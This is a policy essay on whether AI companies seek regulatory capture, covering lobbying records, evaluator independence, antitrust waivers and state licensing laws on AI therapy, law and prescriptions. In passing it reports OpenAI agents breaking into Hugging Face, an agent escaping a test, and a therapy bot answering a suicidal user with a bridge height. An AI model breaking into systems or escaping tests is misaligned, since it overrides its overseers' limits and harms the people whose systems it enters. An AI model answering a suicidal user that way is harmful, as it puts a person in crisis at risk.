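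OpenAI objected to SB 1047 on the reasonable ground that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government, not the states. But seven months later, it proposed to the White House that companies get relief from state laws in return for a voluntary partnership with the federal government. If OpenAI had opposed state rules because it wanted federal ones, we would expect it to have asked for federal rules in that proposal.

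Both sides have paid for election campaigns, but the side seeking lighter rules has committed more money. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Meta set up separate committees. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

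OpenAI's request in September 2026 was a real change from its earlier position. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, which treats the whole campaign for regulation as capture, describes an essay in which Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety regulation. Lehane also endorsed four bills then pending in California, where OpenAI had fought a 2024 bill. But an endorsement commits a company to little, and the amendments OpenAI asks for will be better evidence of what it wants.

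Anthropic's position on preemption changed more than once during 2026. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that preemption should be "surgical" and leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety. The October draft went much further, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it would override so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. By 30 November, Amodei wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in many areas, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

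Public criticism of the draft may have changed Anthropic's mind, or the company may ask for more in public than in private. A company gives up nothing by making generous proposals in an essay, so the next bill Anthropic circulates will be better evidence of which explanation is right.

### What systematic studies have found

The table covers only selected episodes, and a different selection could make the companies look better or worse. A few researchers have tried to be more systematic.

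Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks in the United States, Britain and the EU. Wei and colleagues asked them what outcomes would count as capture and how companies were trying to bring them about.

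Most of the experts worried about weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said barriers to entry weren't yet a goal, because the companies hadn't managed to commercialise their products. The other said the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Vipra and Korinek's work supports this point about fixed costs.

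Most of the experts also didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy. When Wei and colleagues asked how companies exert influence, agenda-setting (steering which problems and remedies officials think about) came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and the industry's influence over academic research in 10. One former congressional staffer said companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", where officials have less information than they do.

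The sample of seventeen people was small, and the researchers found some of them through acquaintances. They also excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so nobody could speak for the companies. The bigger problem now is the study's age, because the expert who saw no commercial motive in early 2024 was describing companies without established products, and by late 2026 Anthropic was selling shares to the public. The argument about billion-dollar training runs is less outdated, at least for firms that train their own models.

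In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns that they regard as mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common categories were influence over public discussion and "elusion of law", which included companies disregarding existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, or interpreting them in contentious ways. Companies and officials most often argued that regulation stifles innovation, and their next most common argument was a complaint about red tape.

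Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that the 249 instances don't measure how much capture there is. A company that breaks a copyright law, for example, hasn't captured it. The study was also likely to find more pressure for weak rules than for strict ones, because none of its 27 patterns is specifically a company asking for a stricter law to burden its rivals. A coder could presumably have put such a case under lobbying, though.

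The results also depended heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. They collected 25 from their own reading and drew the other 75 from Reuters by a structured search. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. The low Reuters figure may only mean that reporters seldom see lobbying, since private meetings rarely make the news. The patterns were also hard to recognise. Two people coded each article, and before discussing their answers they agreed completely on only 21 of the 100. The Reuters articles end in March 2025, so the study can't show whether anything changed when the companies began asking for mandatory rules.

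Written comments to federal agencies leave a fuller record. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the theory that companies capture regulators by swamping them with technical material, but only for the most public channel of influence. Officials may also give more weight to a short comment from a company like OpenAI than to a heavily footnoted one from a university.

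In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use safety work, such as model evaluations and alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended), to keep regulators away by steering officials towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. A company that has designed the only respected test for a danger is well placed to suggest that lawmakers adopt it, and to decide what counts as passing.

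Yew and Judge show how this could work, and OpenAI's 2025 offer of voluntary partnership fits their account. Their argument doesn't establish that a given test is useless or that its designers were insincere. It also applies less well to a law under which a government agency chooses the tests and can block a model that fails them, which is roughly what Amodei asked for in November 2026.

### The evaluators' ties to Anthropic

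In his September essay, Amodei named METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, as the kind of evaluator that should work inside AI companies. Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If he's right, companies could be supervised by people with close ties to them.

Some of the ties are public. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked with Amodei at OpenAI. When the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed in a conflict-of-interest statement that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers and shared a house with its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She and Karnofsky are now married and both work at Anthropic, where she is president.

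The American Conservative adds that Open Philanthropy has helped to fund METR. Karnofsky has left the organisation, so his marriage is weak evidence about METR's incentives today. Its main donor may matter more. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of its grants, invested in Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. (Townhall says that he led the round. Anthropic's announcement at the time named Jaan Tallinn, another donor to AI-safety groups, as the leader and Moskovitz as a participant.)

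METR's reply to such charges is its policy of taking no payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It has also publicly criticised parts of the reasoning in an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, while accepting the report's conclusion that the risk was very low. A sceptic could attribute that acceptance to friendliness towards Anthropic, but a reviewer who honestly thought the risk was low would have reached the same verdict.

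This resembles the cultural capture that Kwak described, which is hard to avoid in such a small field. It isn't evidence that METR has hidden a danger. A government could still refuse to let one organisation examine every company, and could require evaluators to publish their funding.

A direct payment from an AI company to its evaluator would be a simpler conflict of interest. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If the report is right, Accenture would receive an average of $200 million a year, less than half a percent of its revenue of about $70 billion. The firm could afford to lose the contract, but the partners responsible for it might still want to keep it.

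According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June framework called for evaluators with no financial ties to the developer, and for a system of assigning them so that companies couldn't shop around. Its October draft let companies pay evaluators directly. This change deserves suspicion, and the June wording would be easy to restore.

Public testing would avoid the payment problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that with only about five frontier labs, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. But the government would need enough staff to keep up with every release.

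In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR can't. Even an evaluator with no ties to anyone would have this weakness. On paper, Amodei's November outline addresses it by giving a public authority the power to block a model. The desks and access badges that companies offer voluntarily don't address it.

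### The antitrust waiver

Amodei also wrote that the government might need to issue "a narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to wait six months before training better models, a court could treat that like an agreement by three oil companies to pump less oil.

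AI companies that agreed to slow down together might violate antitrust law even if their intentions were good. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Companies that sincerely wanted to slow down together would therefore need an antitrust waiver, as would companies that wanted a cartel, so governments can't infer a company's motive from its request for one.

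We would learn more from the wording of an antitrust waiver. Congress wrote a narrow one in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which let companies exchange information about cyber threats. The act expressly did not permit them to fix prices, divide up markets or exchange information about future competitive plans. A similar waiver for AI would let Anthropic tell OpenAI how an agent had escaped from a test. It wouldn't let them agree on when to train their next models, which is what critics reasonably fear.

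If Congress set the pace by law, the companies would not need to agree on it among themselves. Mynavi News's list of the five principles Amodei proposed in November includes no antitrust waiver. The cartel objection is therefore much stronger against the voluntary coordination he suggested in September than against the statute he asked for later. Companies could still lobby for a slow pace because it suits them, but officials would have to set it in public, and a court could review their decision.

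### Pressure from cheap open-weight models

Competition from open-weight models is also an obvious commercial worry for the companies. These models are cheaper than the leading closed American ones, and Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that they were just over four months behind. Axios had reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about Chinese open-weight models.

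Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that this was "very suspicious timing" for a call to slow down, but she believes the companies' safety concerns are genuine. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, also believes the concerns are genuine but warns against letting the companies form "a safety cartel". Both think the companies have mixed motives, which seems more likely than fear or greed alone.

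But slowing frontier development would not by itself protect Anthropic from cheap rivals. If its next model arrived six months late while open-weight developers kept working at their usual speed, the four-month gap would disappear. A slowdown helps the leading companies against open-weight models only if something also slows open-weight developers, such as a rule against publishing weights or a shortage of chips.

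Anthropic has long supported limits on exporting advanced chips to China, and Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI now backs a bill to tighten them. Those limits would hurt the companies' rivals more directly than a testing law would. Supporters can point out that a chip limit may be the only practical way to slow a developer whom Congress can't regulate. Even so, critics who suspect the companies of self-interest would do better to examine export controls and restrictions on open weights than a duty to publish safety reports.

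It also isn't clear how much financial pressure the companies were under. The American Conservative argues that they want to slow the AI race because they are losing money on it. Karpf, a critic of Anthropic, describes the company as winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row. A company in the lead might still want to freeze the race, but its motive would be to keep that lead, not to stop losing money.

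### What the companies have given up

Anthropic has put some burdens on itself first, which a company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have no reason to do. According to Mynavi News, it postponed the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and says it will wait longer if its security isn't ready. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It's also trying out a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on improving the next one.

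These costs are real but moderate. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic released two new frontier models in November, the month it listed on the stock market. It therefore had something new to sell during the delay. Karpf had complained in September that Amodei was worried enough to write an essay but not to postpone the listing.

Amodei defended Anthropic's record at more length when Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, asked what kind of company it was. He listed costly decisions, which thezvi summarises. The decisions differ a great deal in what they show.

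- Delaying the release of its Mythos model gave up revenue while competitors could catch up. This is good evidence of sincerity.
- Strict filters on biology questions annoy paying customers, including scientists with harmless projects. So is this.
- Refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies also gives up revenue, although it wins favour with some American politicians.
- Support for export controls is poor evidence, because the controls hold back Anthropic's rivals.
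- Support for SB 53 cost little, because Anthropic already published most of what the law requires.

Calvin's own list includes the October draft, $500 billion in computing deals, and a revised safety policy that dropped Anthropic's promise to stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that its models were safe. thezvi thinks Anthropic did make substantial sacrifices, and that other considerations sometimes left it little choice.

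A sacrifice can also be an investment. If a strict law were worth $10 billion to Anthropic, the company could profit by spending $1 billion to look responsible. This motive can't be ruled out, but it requires Anthropic to expect that Congress will act and that the law will favour the company. It could not count on either in 2026. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, National Review, 2026) reported "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" for the November proposals.

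Whether a company is sincere matters less than both sides suppose. Even a sincere company can write a bad bill, because its staff will naturally think the rules that suit them are reasonable.

### Which direction the record supports

Up to the end of 2025, AI companies mostly used their influence to push for weaker rules. OpenAI sought lighter treatment under the EU's law, several companies opposed SB 1047, and far more money went into elections to resist state regulation than to support it. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry influence would weaken regulation in this way. The main exception was Altman's request for licences, but two years later OpenAI asked for relief from state laws.

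Industry pressure alone isn't capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. Newsom may have vetoed SB 1047 because the companies opposed it, but several members of Congress and prominent academics opposed it too. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, and that it covered them whether or not anyone used them for something risky. So the case for corrosive capture is plausible but unproved.

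There is even less evidence of capture through barriers to entry, because Congress hasn't passed the kind of law that would create them. The White House also showed little sign of working for Anthropic in June 2026, when it forced the company's newest models offline. thezvi's *AI #173* says that officials acted on a weakness Amazon had reported in the models' safeguards, after Amodei failed to persuade them that a shutdown was unnecessary.

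The companies' public requests changed in 2026. Both leading companies asked for mandatory federal rules, and Anthropic asked for a regulator that could stop a model. Both companies also now have much more revenue to protect and face cheaper rivals. Sacks's accusation therefore deserves more weight than Andreessen's did in 2023, though it is still a prediction about a law that doesn't exist.

The October draft is the best available evidence of the legal language a company wanted. Its most criticized provisions would have weakened regulation by overriding state laws, setting a very high threshold for federal intervention and letting developers pay their own evaluators. A legislator worried about capture could remove all three provisions and keep the testing requirement.

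## Occupational licensing, and laws that keep AI out of licensed professions

Therapists, doctors and lawyers could lose work to AI. Licensing laws already stop unlicensed people from competing with them, and critics accuse Anthropic of wanting a law that would protect it in the same way. Economists have studied licensing laws for decades, and several American states have begun to apply them to AI.

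### How a licence works

A state legislature usually passes the basic statute for a licensed occupation and leaves much of the detail to a board, which screens applicants and disciplines licence-holders. According to the Cato Institute's *Case Against State Occupational Licensing Boards*, the law requires active members of the occupation to hold a majority of votes on about 85% of the country's 1,700 or more boards. Allensworth (2017) studied all 1,790 boards she could identify for *Foxes at the Henhouse*, and writes there that licensing tends to raise prices, with dubious effects on quality.

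Licensing requirements vary widely. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from home repair. A painting contractor in Massachusetts only has to pay $250. Someone spraying for pests in Oregon must be at least 18, pay $206 and pass two exams. A plumber in Rhode Island must be at least 22, pay $737, pass two exams and have five years of experience, a requirement that matters far more than the fees.

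Boards also pursue unlicensed people for what lawyers call unauthorised practice. A board typically starts with a letter telling the person to stop, and a fine or prosecution may follow. North Carolina's dental board sent such letters to people who whitened teeth in shopping malls and charged less than dentists. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the board of suppressing competition. The Institute for Justice's *The Power of Licensing Boards* explains that in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a board run by members of the occupation can be liable under antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it. (The institute sues states over licensing laws, so it has a stake in this argument.) Legislators targeted software well before chatbots. In 2016 South Carolina's legislature overrode the governor's veto of a bill to shut down an online eye test.

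Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, compared licensing to the medieval guilds, in which members of a craft decided who could practise it. He observed that the demand for a licence almost always came from members of the occupation rather than from customers who had been cheated, because barbers, for example, care far more about the rules for barbers than their customers do. Stigler later built his theory of regulation on the same imbalance. A board with the power to exclude people can also do so for irrelevant reasons. In the 1950s, pharmacists in Texas and vets in Washington State had to swear that they weren't communists before they could practise.

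Friedman distinguished licensing from two milder rules. Under registration, people must put their names on a list, but nobody can refuse them. Under certification, the government vouches for people who pass a test and reserves a title for them, but anyone may still do the work. In most states, for example, anybody could work as an accountant, but only people who had passed the exam could call themselves certified public accountants. Friedman thought liberal principles didn't justify licensing even for doctors, and he chose medicine as his main example because the case for licensing was strongest there.

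Licensing has spread widely since then. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found that it affected nearly 30% of American workers, and that more than 1,100 occupations required a licence in at least one state. In a newer federal survey, about one in five workers held a licence. The surveys asked different questions, but by either figure, licences now cover more workers than unions do.

### Wages, prices and quality

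Comparing workers who have a licence with workers who don't can't isolate the licence's effect, because the two groups may differ in ability or ambition. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, instead tested whether an occupation had higher wages or fewer workers in states where more of its members held licences, after allowing for average differences between states and between occupations. Minnesota, for instance, licenses dental assistants and Wisconsin doesn't. The method works only if the remaining differences in licensing are arbitrary. If Minnesota licensed dental assistants for a reason that also affected their pay, the comparison would be misleading.

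Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing an occupation raises wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, and cuts employment by 29%. The fall in employment suggests that a licence isn't a good deal for workers, since more of them would want to enter the occupation if it were. The extra pay makes up for only about 60% of what the required training costs them. Buyers pay higher prices, but they also value the work more, which offsets about 80% of the increase. Overall, they estimate that licensing destroys about 12% of the value that workers and buyers together get from the occupation, and that workers bear 70% of the loss.

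Occupations lobby for licensing even though workers lose most from it, because a new licensing law often exempts people who already do the work. They get the higher wages without the training that later entrants must complete.

Farronato and colleagues measured quality more directly, using more than a million requests that customers posted over about eight months on a website for hiring plumbers, painters and other tradespeople. The website showed a badge once it had verified a professional's licence, which took a median of six days after the professional uploaded the proof. Customers didn't hire the same person more often once the badge appeared, which suggests they didn't care about licences. They did respond to a professional's first review. In a separate survey, fewer than 1% of customers listed a licence among their top three reasons for choosing somebody.

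Licensing laws could still be useful, because customers may ignore licences on the assumption that the state keeps bad plumbers out. So the researchers also scored how strict each state's rules were for each occupation. Compared with average rules, fairly strict ones (one standard deviation above average) reduced the number of offers a customer received by about 2% and raised the price paid by about 3%. Customers were no more likely to leave a five-star review or to use the website again. The estimate is precise enough to make a rise of more than about one percentage point in five-star reviews unlikely. A later version of the study (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) includes some evidence that customers treat reviews and licences as substitutes.

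But customers usually write reviews soon after the job, so a five-star review won't reflect an electrician's mistake that starts a fire four years later. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that their data would miss dangers that customers can't see, harm to other people, and very rare but serious errors.

Kleiner and Soltas studied occupations that some states license and others don't, and they write that their main findings are "uninformative" about doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. When they extrapolated to such occupations, they estimated that a licence raises what buyers are willing to pay by 50%, enough to make licensing worthwhile. That extrapolation is shaky, but people who cite the 12% loss against rules for AI doctors are relying on a study whose estimate for human doctors favours licensing.

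### The midwives

A century ago, most American women gave birth at home under the care of either a doctor or a midwife. About 700 mothers died for every 100,000 live births. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states and at least a dozen cities began to require midwives to hold a licence. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) uses the different dates of these laws to estimate their effect, comparing the change in each state's death rate after its law with the change in other states over the same years.

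Maternal deaths fell by 7–8% where midwives needed a licence, or roughly 50 fewer deaths per 100,000 births at the death rate of the time. Anderson and colleagues found that better hygiene in general didn't seem to explain the fall, even though states passed these laws while people were learning about germs. If hygiene were the cause, other deaths from infection should have fallen too, so they checked deaths from sepsis and tetanus unrelated to childbirth.

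The exact figure deserves some caution, because midwives attended only about half of births in 1900 and about an eighth by 1935. If they attended a quarter on average, and their patients died at the same rate as other mothers, deaths among those patients would have had to fall by about 30% to reduce total maternal deaths by 7–8%. That's possible, since infections caused a large share of the deaths and handwashing prevents many infections, but it is a lot to expect from some of these laws, such as Mississippi's, which required no exam.

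The history doesn't fully support either side. Doctors led the campaign against midwives, many of whom were black or foreign-born and had little political influence, and some doctors wanted to abolish midwifery altogether. Yet studies from the time found that mothers did worse with a doctor than with a trained midwife, partly because doctors carried infections from their other patients. These laws probably saved thousands of lives, even though the doctors who pushed for them had a commercial interest and made unfair accusations against midwives.

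A licence seems most likely to raise quality when buyers can't judge the service, even afterwards, and when errors are severe and lasting. A plumber's customer can usually tell whether a tap still drips. A woman in labour couldn't see bacteria on a midwife's hands, and the infection could kill her before she had a chance to choose a better midwife. It also helps if practitioners can meet the requirement at a reasonable cost. The midwives could learn to wash their hands and to call a doctor when something went wrong, and keep working. Abolishing midwifery would have left many poor women with a doctor they couldn't afford, or with nobody.

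### What Illinois did about AI therapy

Therapy fits these conditions fairly well. A person in distress is in a poor position to judge the advice, and a bad response to somebody who is suicidal can't be undone. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. It also limits what therapists themselves may do with AI. They may not let it

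- make therapeutic decisions on its own;
- communicate with clients therapeutically;
- produce treatment plans without the therapist's review and approval;
- detect emotions or mental states.

Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing, keeping notes and finding outside services, as long as they take full responsibility for its use. Before using AI on a recorded or transcribed session, they must get the client's written consent, and clicking to accept general terms of use doesn't count. The state's professional regulation department can investigate violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each one. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that doesn't claim to offer therapy.

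The size of the penalty depends on how the department counts violations, which the act doesn't specify. If each conversation is a violation, 10,000 conversations could cost a company $100 million. If offering the product is a single violation, the fine would be negligible for OpenAI but might matter to a start-up.

It's also unclear how far the act applies to a general chatbot. It defines therapy broadly, as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, and many people use ChatGPT for something like that. But OpenAI can reply that it offers a general assistant and not therapy. A company can't say that about an app it built specifically for therapy and tested with psychologists. The maker of one such app, Ash, stopped serving people in Illinois. It told users there that the law had banned apps like its own while leaving the riskier chatbots alone, the Associated Press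 reported in September 2025. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but its reading of the act is plausible.

The midwife laws offer only limited support for the Illinois act, because they let a midwife who met the standard carry on. The act contains no standard that a chatbot could meet. A company might run ten successful trials and still be unable to offer its product, even under a therapist's supervision, since the therapist can't let it communicate with clients therapeutically. This is closer to the abolition that some doctors wanted in the 1910s. (A legislator could fairly answer that nobody knew in 2025 what a good standard would be, though that is an argument for a law that expires.)

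The Illinois legislature unanimously passed an act prohibiting AI therapy, according to OPEN MINDS's *Eyes on AI*. The act was supported by the Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members include therapists, and by the state department that issues their licences. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes a statement that the act protects patients from unqualified AI products while also "protecting the jobs" of the state's mental health workers, an aim that supporters of licensing laws seldom state so openly.

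That doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. The therapists may have persuaded legislators by describing real patients whom chatbots had harmed. But the ban on supervised conversations deserves the same suspicion as the Texas truck limits, because it's hard to see how it protects patients when a therapist is already responsible for the result.

### Protecting a title instead of the work

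California chose a milder rule. AB 489, which took effect in January 2026, forbids AI companies from using words or design features that imply that advice comes from a person with a health licence. A chatbot may still discuss a patient's symptoms, but it may not call itself a doctor. The state's licensing boards enforce the law, and each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill with a large union of health workers.

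AB 489 resembles what Friedman called certification, because it protects a title without restricting the work itself. Doctors may still gain from it if patients trust chatbots less. But a patient who wrongly believes that a human doctor has read her message has been misled about something important, and even a minimal state punishes fraud. The law places almost no burden on honest companies. Its weakness is that a chatbot can still give terrible advice without claiming to be a doctor.

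A New York Senate bill introduced in 2025, S7263, goes much further. It covers law, medicine and many other professions, and would make a chatbot's owner liable for any substantive response that would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give. Telling users that they are talking to a machine wouldn't remove the liability. But nobody has drawn a clear line between information, which anyone may give, and professional advice. A library book can explain how eviction works, but if a tenant asks a chatbot what to do about a particular eviction notice, the useful answer is the one most likely to count as practising law.

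In 2023 Joshua Browder, the founder of DoNotPay, planned to have an AI system feed arguments to a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. He dropped the plan, saying that state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution. The FTC later accused the company of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC only had to show that the company couldn't support its claims, which doesn't require reserving any work for lawyers.

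In March 2026 the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Chicago. It alleged that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. The insurer had to pay lawyers to answer her court filings, although she was the one using ChatGPT. If the allegation is true, bad legal advice can cost third parties money, so "let the buyer choose" is an incomplete answer. But a court can already penalise somebody who keeps filing baseless claims, whoever or whatever wrote them.

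### Utah's trial with prescriptions

Utah has moved in the other direction. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend a rule so that a company can try something under supervision. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a start-up, could use AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case. The trial covers about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions, but not opioid painkillers or drugs for attention disorders, which people often misuse. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI system works alone. Doctronic also bought malpractice insurance for the system.

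The company reported that in 500 urgent-care cases its system had chosen the same treatment as doctors 99.2% of the time. That's encouraging, but the company ran the comparison itself, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription. The 250 checks are more relevant, and they would catch a common error, though not necessarily a rare one. If doctors found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases. That rate would be alarming for missed drug interactions, but it wouldn't matter much for renewals written for 90 days instead of 60.

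The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, warned that AI without doctors' involvement poses serious risks to patients. His warning is consistent with both a guild's self-interest and a careful doctor's concern. A patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets because no appointment is available is also at serious risk, so the trial needs to count missed doses as well as wrong ones. Utah's approach at least resembles the better midwife laws, because it lets newcomers do the work once they have shown competence.

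### Harm and benefit so far

Most of the evidence that chatbots harm people who use them for therapy comes from individual cases. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. These are one side's claims, and a single case can't show how often this happens or how many people a chatbot has talked out of suicide. But the number at risk is large. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its users in a given week, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

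A Stanford team led by Jared Moore tested chatbots on messages that suggested delusions or suicidal thoughts, and found that they responded badly more often than human therapists did. In one test, a user who had just lost a job asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. One therapy bot expressed sympathy and then gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge.

However, a Dartmouth team published a randomised trial of a purpose-built chatbot, Therabot, in 2025. The team enrolled 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and gave about half of them the chatbot for four weeks while the others waited. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in those who used Therabot, considerably more than in the waiting group. The researchers had built Therabot themselves, and they monitored its messages so that they could step in. It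 is also easier to show a benefit over a waiting list than over another treatment, though a waiting list is the right comparison for people who can't find or afford a therapist.

The Illinois act fits this evidence badly. The best-known harms involve general chatbots, which the act may not cover, and the best-known benefit comes from the kind of specialised, supervised product it forbids. A rule that required therapy apps to pass trials, and all large chatbots to respond safely to suicidal users, would fit the evidence much better.

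An Oxford team ran a randomised study in which about 1,300 people in Britain read a description of symptoms and decided what was wrong and where to seek help. When AI models were given the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Those using the models often left out important facts or misunderstood the answer. The models were from 2024, and newer ones are far more capable, so the gap may have narrowed. A model's exam score is still poor evidence of what it does for patients, and regulators should ask for trials with real people.

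AI has done better as an assistant to professionals. In a 2025 study of nearly 40,000 patient visits at clinics in Nairobi, clinicians who had an AI system checking their work made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI helped run the study, so an independent replication would be valuable. The finding suggests that AI can still be useful when a human stays in charge. It doesn't show that a human must be in charge where no clinician is available, and these laws make that situation worse.

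### Could the professions capture an AI regulator?

Sacks worries that Anthropic would capture a federal AI regulator. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, thinks other groups could capture it too. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he agrees that regulated firms often shape the rules, but observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to entry in recent decades. He argues that AI threatens the income of teachers, hospitals, banks, lawyers and the media, and that together they have far more political influence than a few AI developers.

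A single agency with general authority over AI would give these groups one place to lobby, which Ball calls "a legal chokepoint". Lawyers could ask it to require that a lawyer review any contract AI drafts, and radiologists could ask for a similar rule for scans. Each rule would sound like a safety measure, but together they could keep people from getting much use out of the technology. Ball accepts that these groups are entitled to argue for their interests. But he thinks the choice between cheaper services for the public and secure incomes for a profession is political, so elected legislators should make it openly, not an agency that is supposed to be technical.

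The state laws support part of this argument. Professional groups backed the measures in Illinois and California and criticised the one in Utah, and they have a direct financial interest in all three. Ball's observation about technology companies is less accurate now, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since asked for binding federal rules. They might well make a bargain with the professions, for instance by accepting a lawyer's review of legal answers in return for protection from lawsuits.

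The same laws are hard to reconcile with Ball's conclusion. Illinois has no central AI regulator, and its therapists got their law from the legislature, where Ball wants such decisions made. The vote was unanimous, which doesn't suggest that legislators struggled with the trade-off. Professions also already have hundreds of boards that act as chokepoints. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work* describes how cosmetology boards tried to bring African-style hair braiding under their control as it became popular, which limited the number of braiders and raised prices. Boards would keep those powers even if no federal AI agency were created.

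Ball's argument is stronger against an agency with broad powers than against one with narrow powers. If Congress lets an agency regulate any use of AI that could harm the public, every profession has a reason to lobby it, but a therapists' association would have no reason to lobby an agency that may only test whether the most capable models help people make pathogens or break into computer systems. Officials might later try to expand a narrow mandate, as Higgs would expect, but they would need Congress or a lenient court to let them.

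### Dangers that these laws don't touch

Laws about professional work and laws about frontier models address different dangers, even when both are called AI safety. Marketing a model as a therapist can violate the Illinois act even if the model is small enough to run on a phone. But the act doesn't prohibit the most capable model in the world from helping a user design a virus, because that isn't therapy, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't practising a licensed profession either.

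A state could therefore pass every one of these measures, leave many people without affordable legal or medical help, and be no safer from an engineered epidemic. Likewise, critics can make a strong case that the Illinois act protects therapists at the expense of patients, but that case has no bearing on whether a government should test a frontier model before its release.

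## Licences and government approval for AI developers

No American statute yet requires frontier models to have government approval or their developers to hold a licence, so the most detailed proposals borrow from other industries.

### From application to revocation

*Certified Safe* borrows from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. The scheme approves models one at a time. It would become a developer licence if the regulator also checked the company at the start and could shut it out at the end:

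1. The company applies. It shows that it can protect a model's weights from theft, and names the people responsible for safety.
2. Before each training run above a set amount of computing, the company asks for a training authorisation. It describes the model, gives a timeline and predicts how the model's abilities will grow. The regulator checks that the agreed safety and security measures are in place.
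3. During training, the regulator monitors progress and writes a list of requirements for release. The company plans an experiment to test each one.
4. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator verifies the results. If the model passes, the regulator issues a "deployment card" that states how the company may release it.
5. After release, the company has to maintain its safeguards and report serious incidents.
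6. If the company breaks the conditions, the regulator can suspend or revoke the licence. American agencies must usually give written warning and a chance to comply first, unless the violation was wilful or public safety requires faster action.

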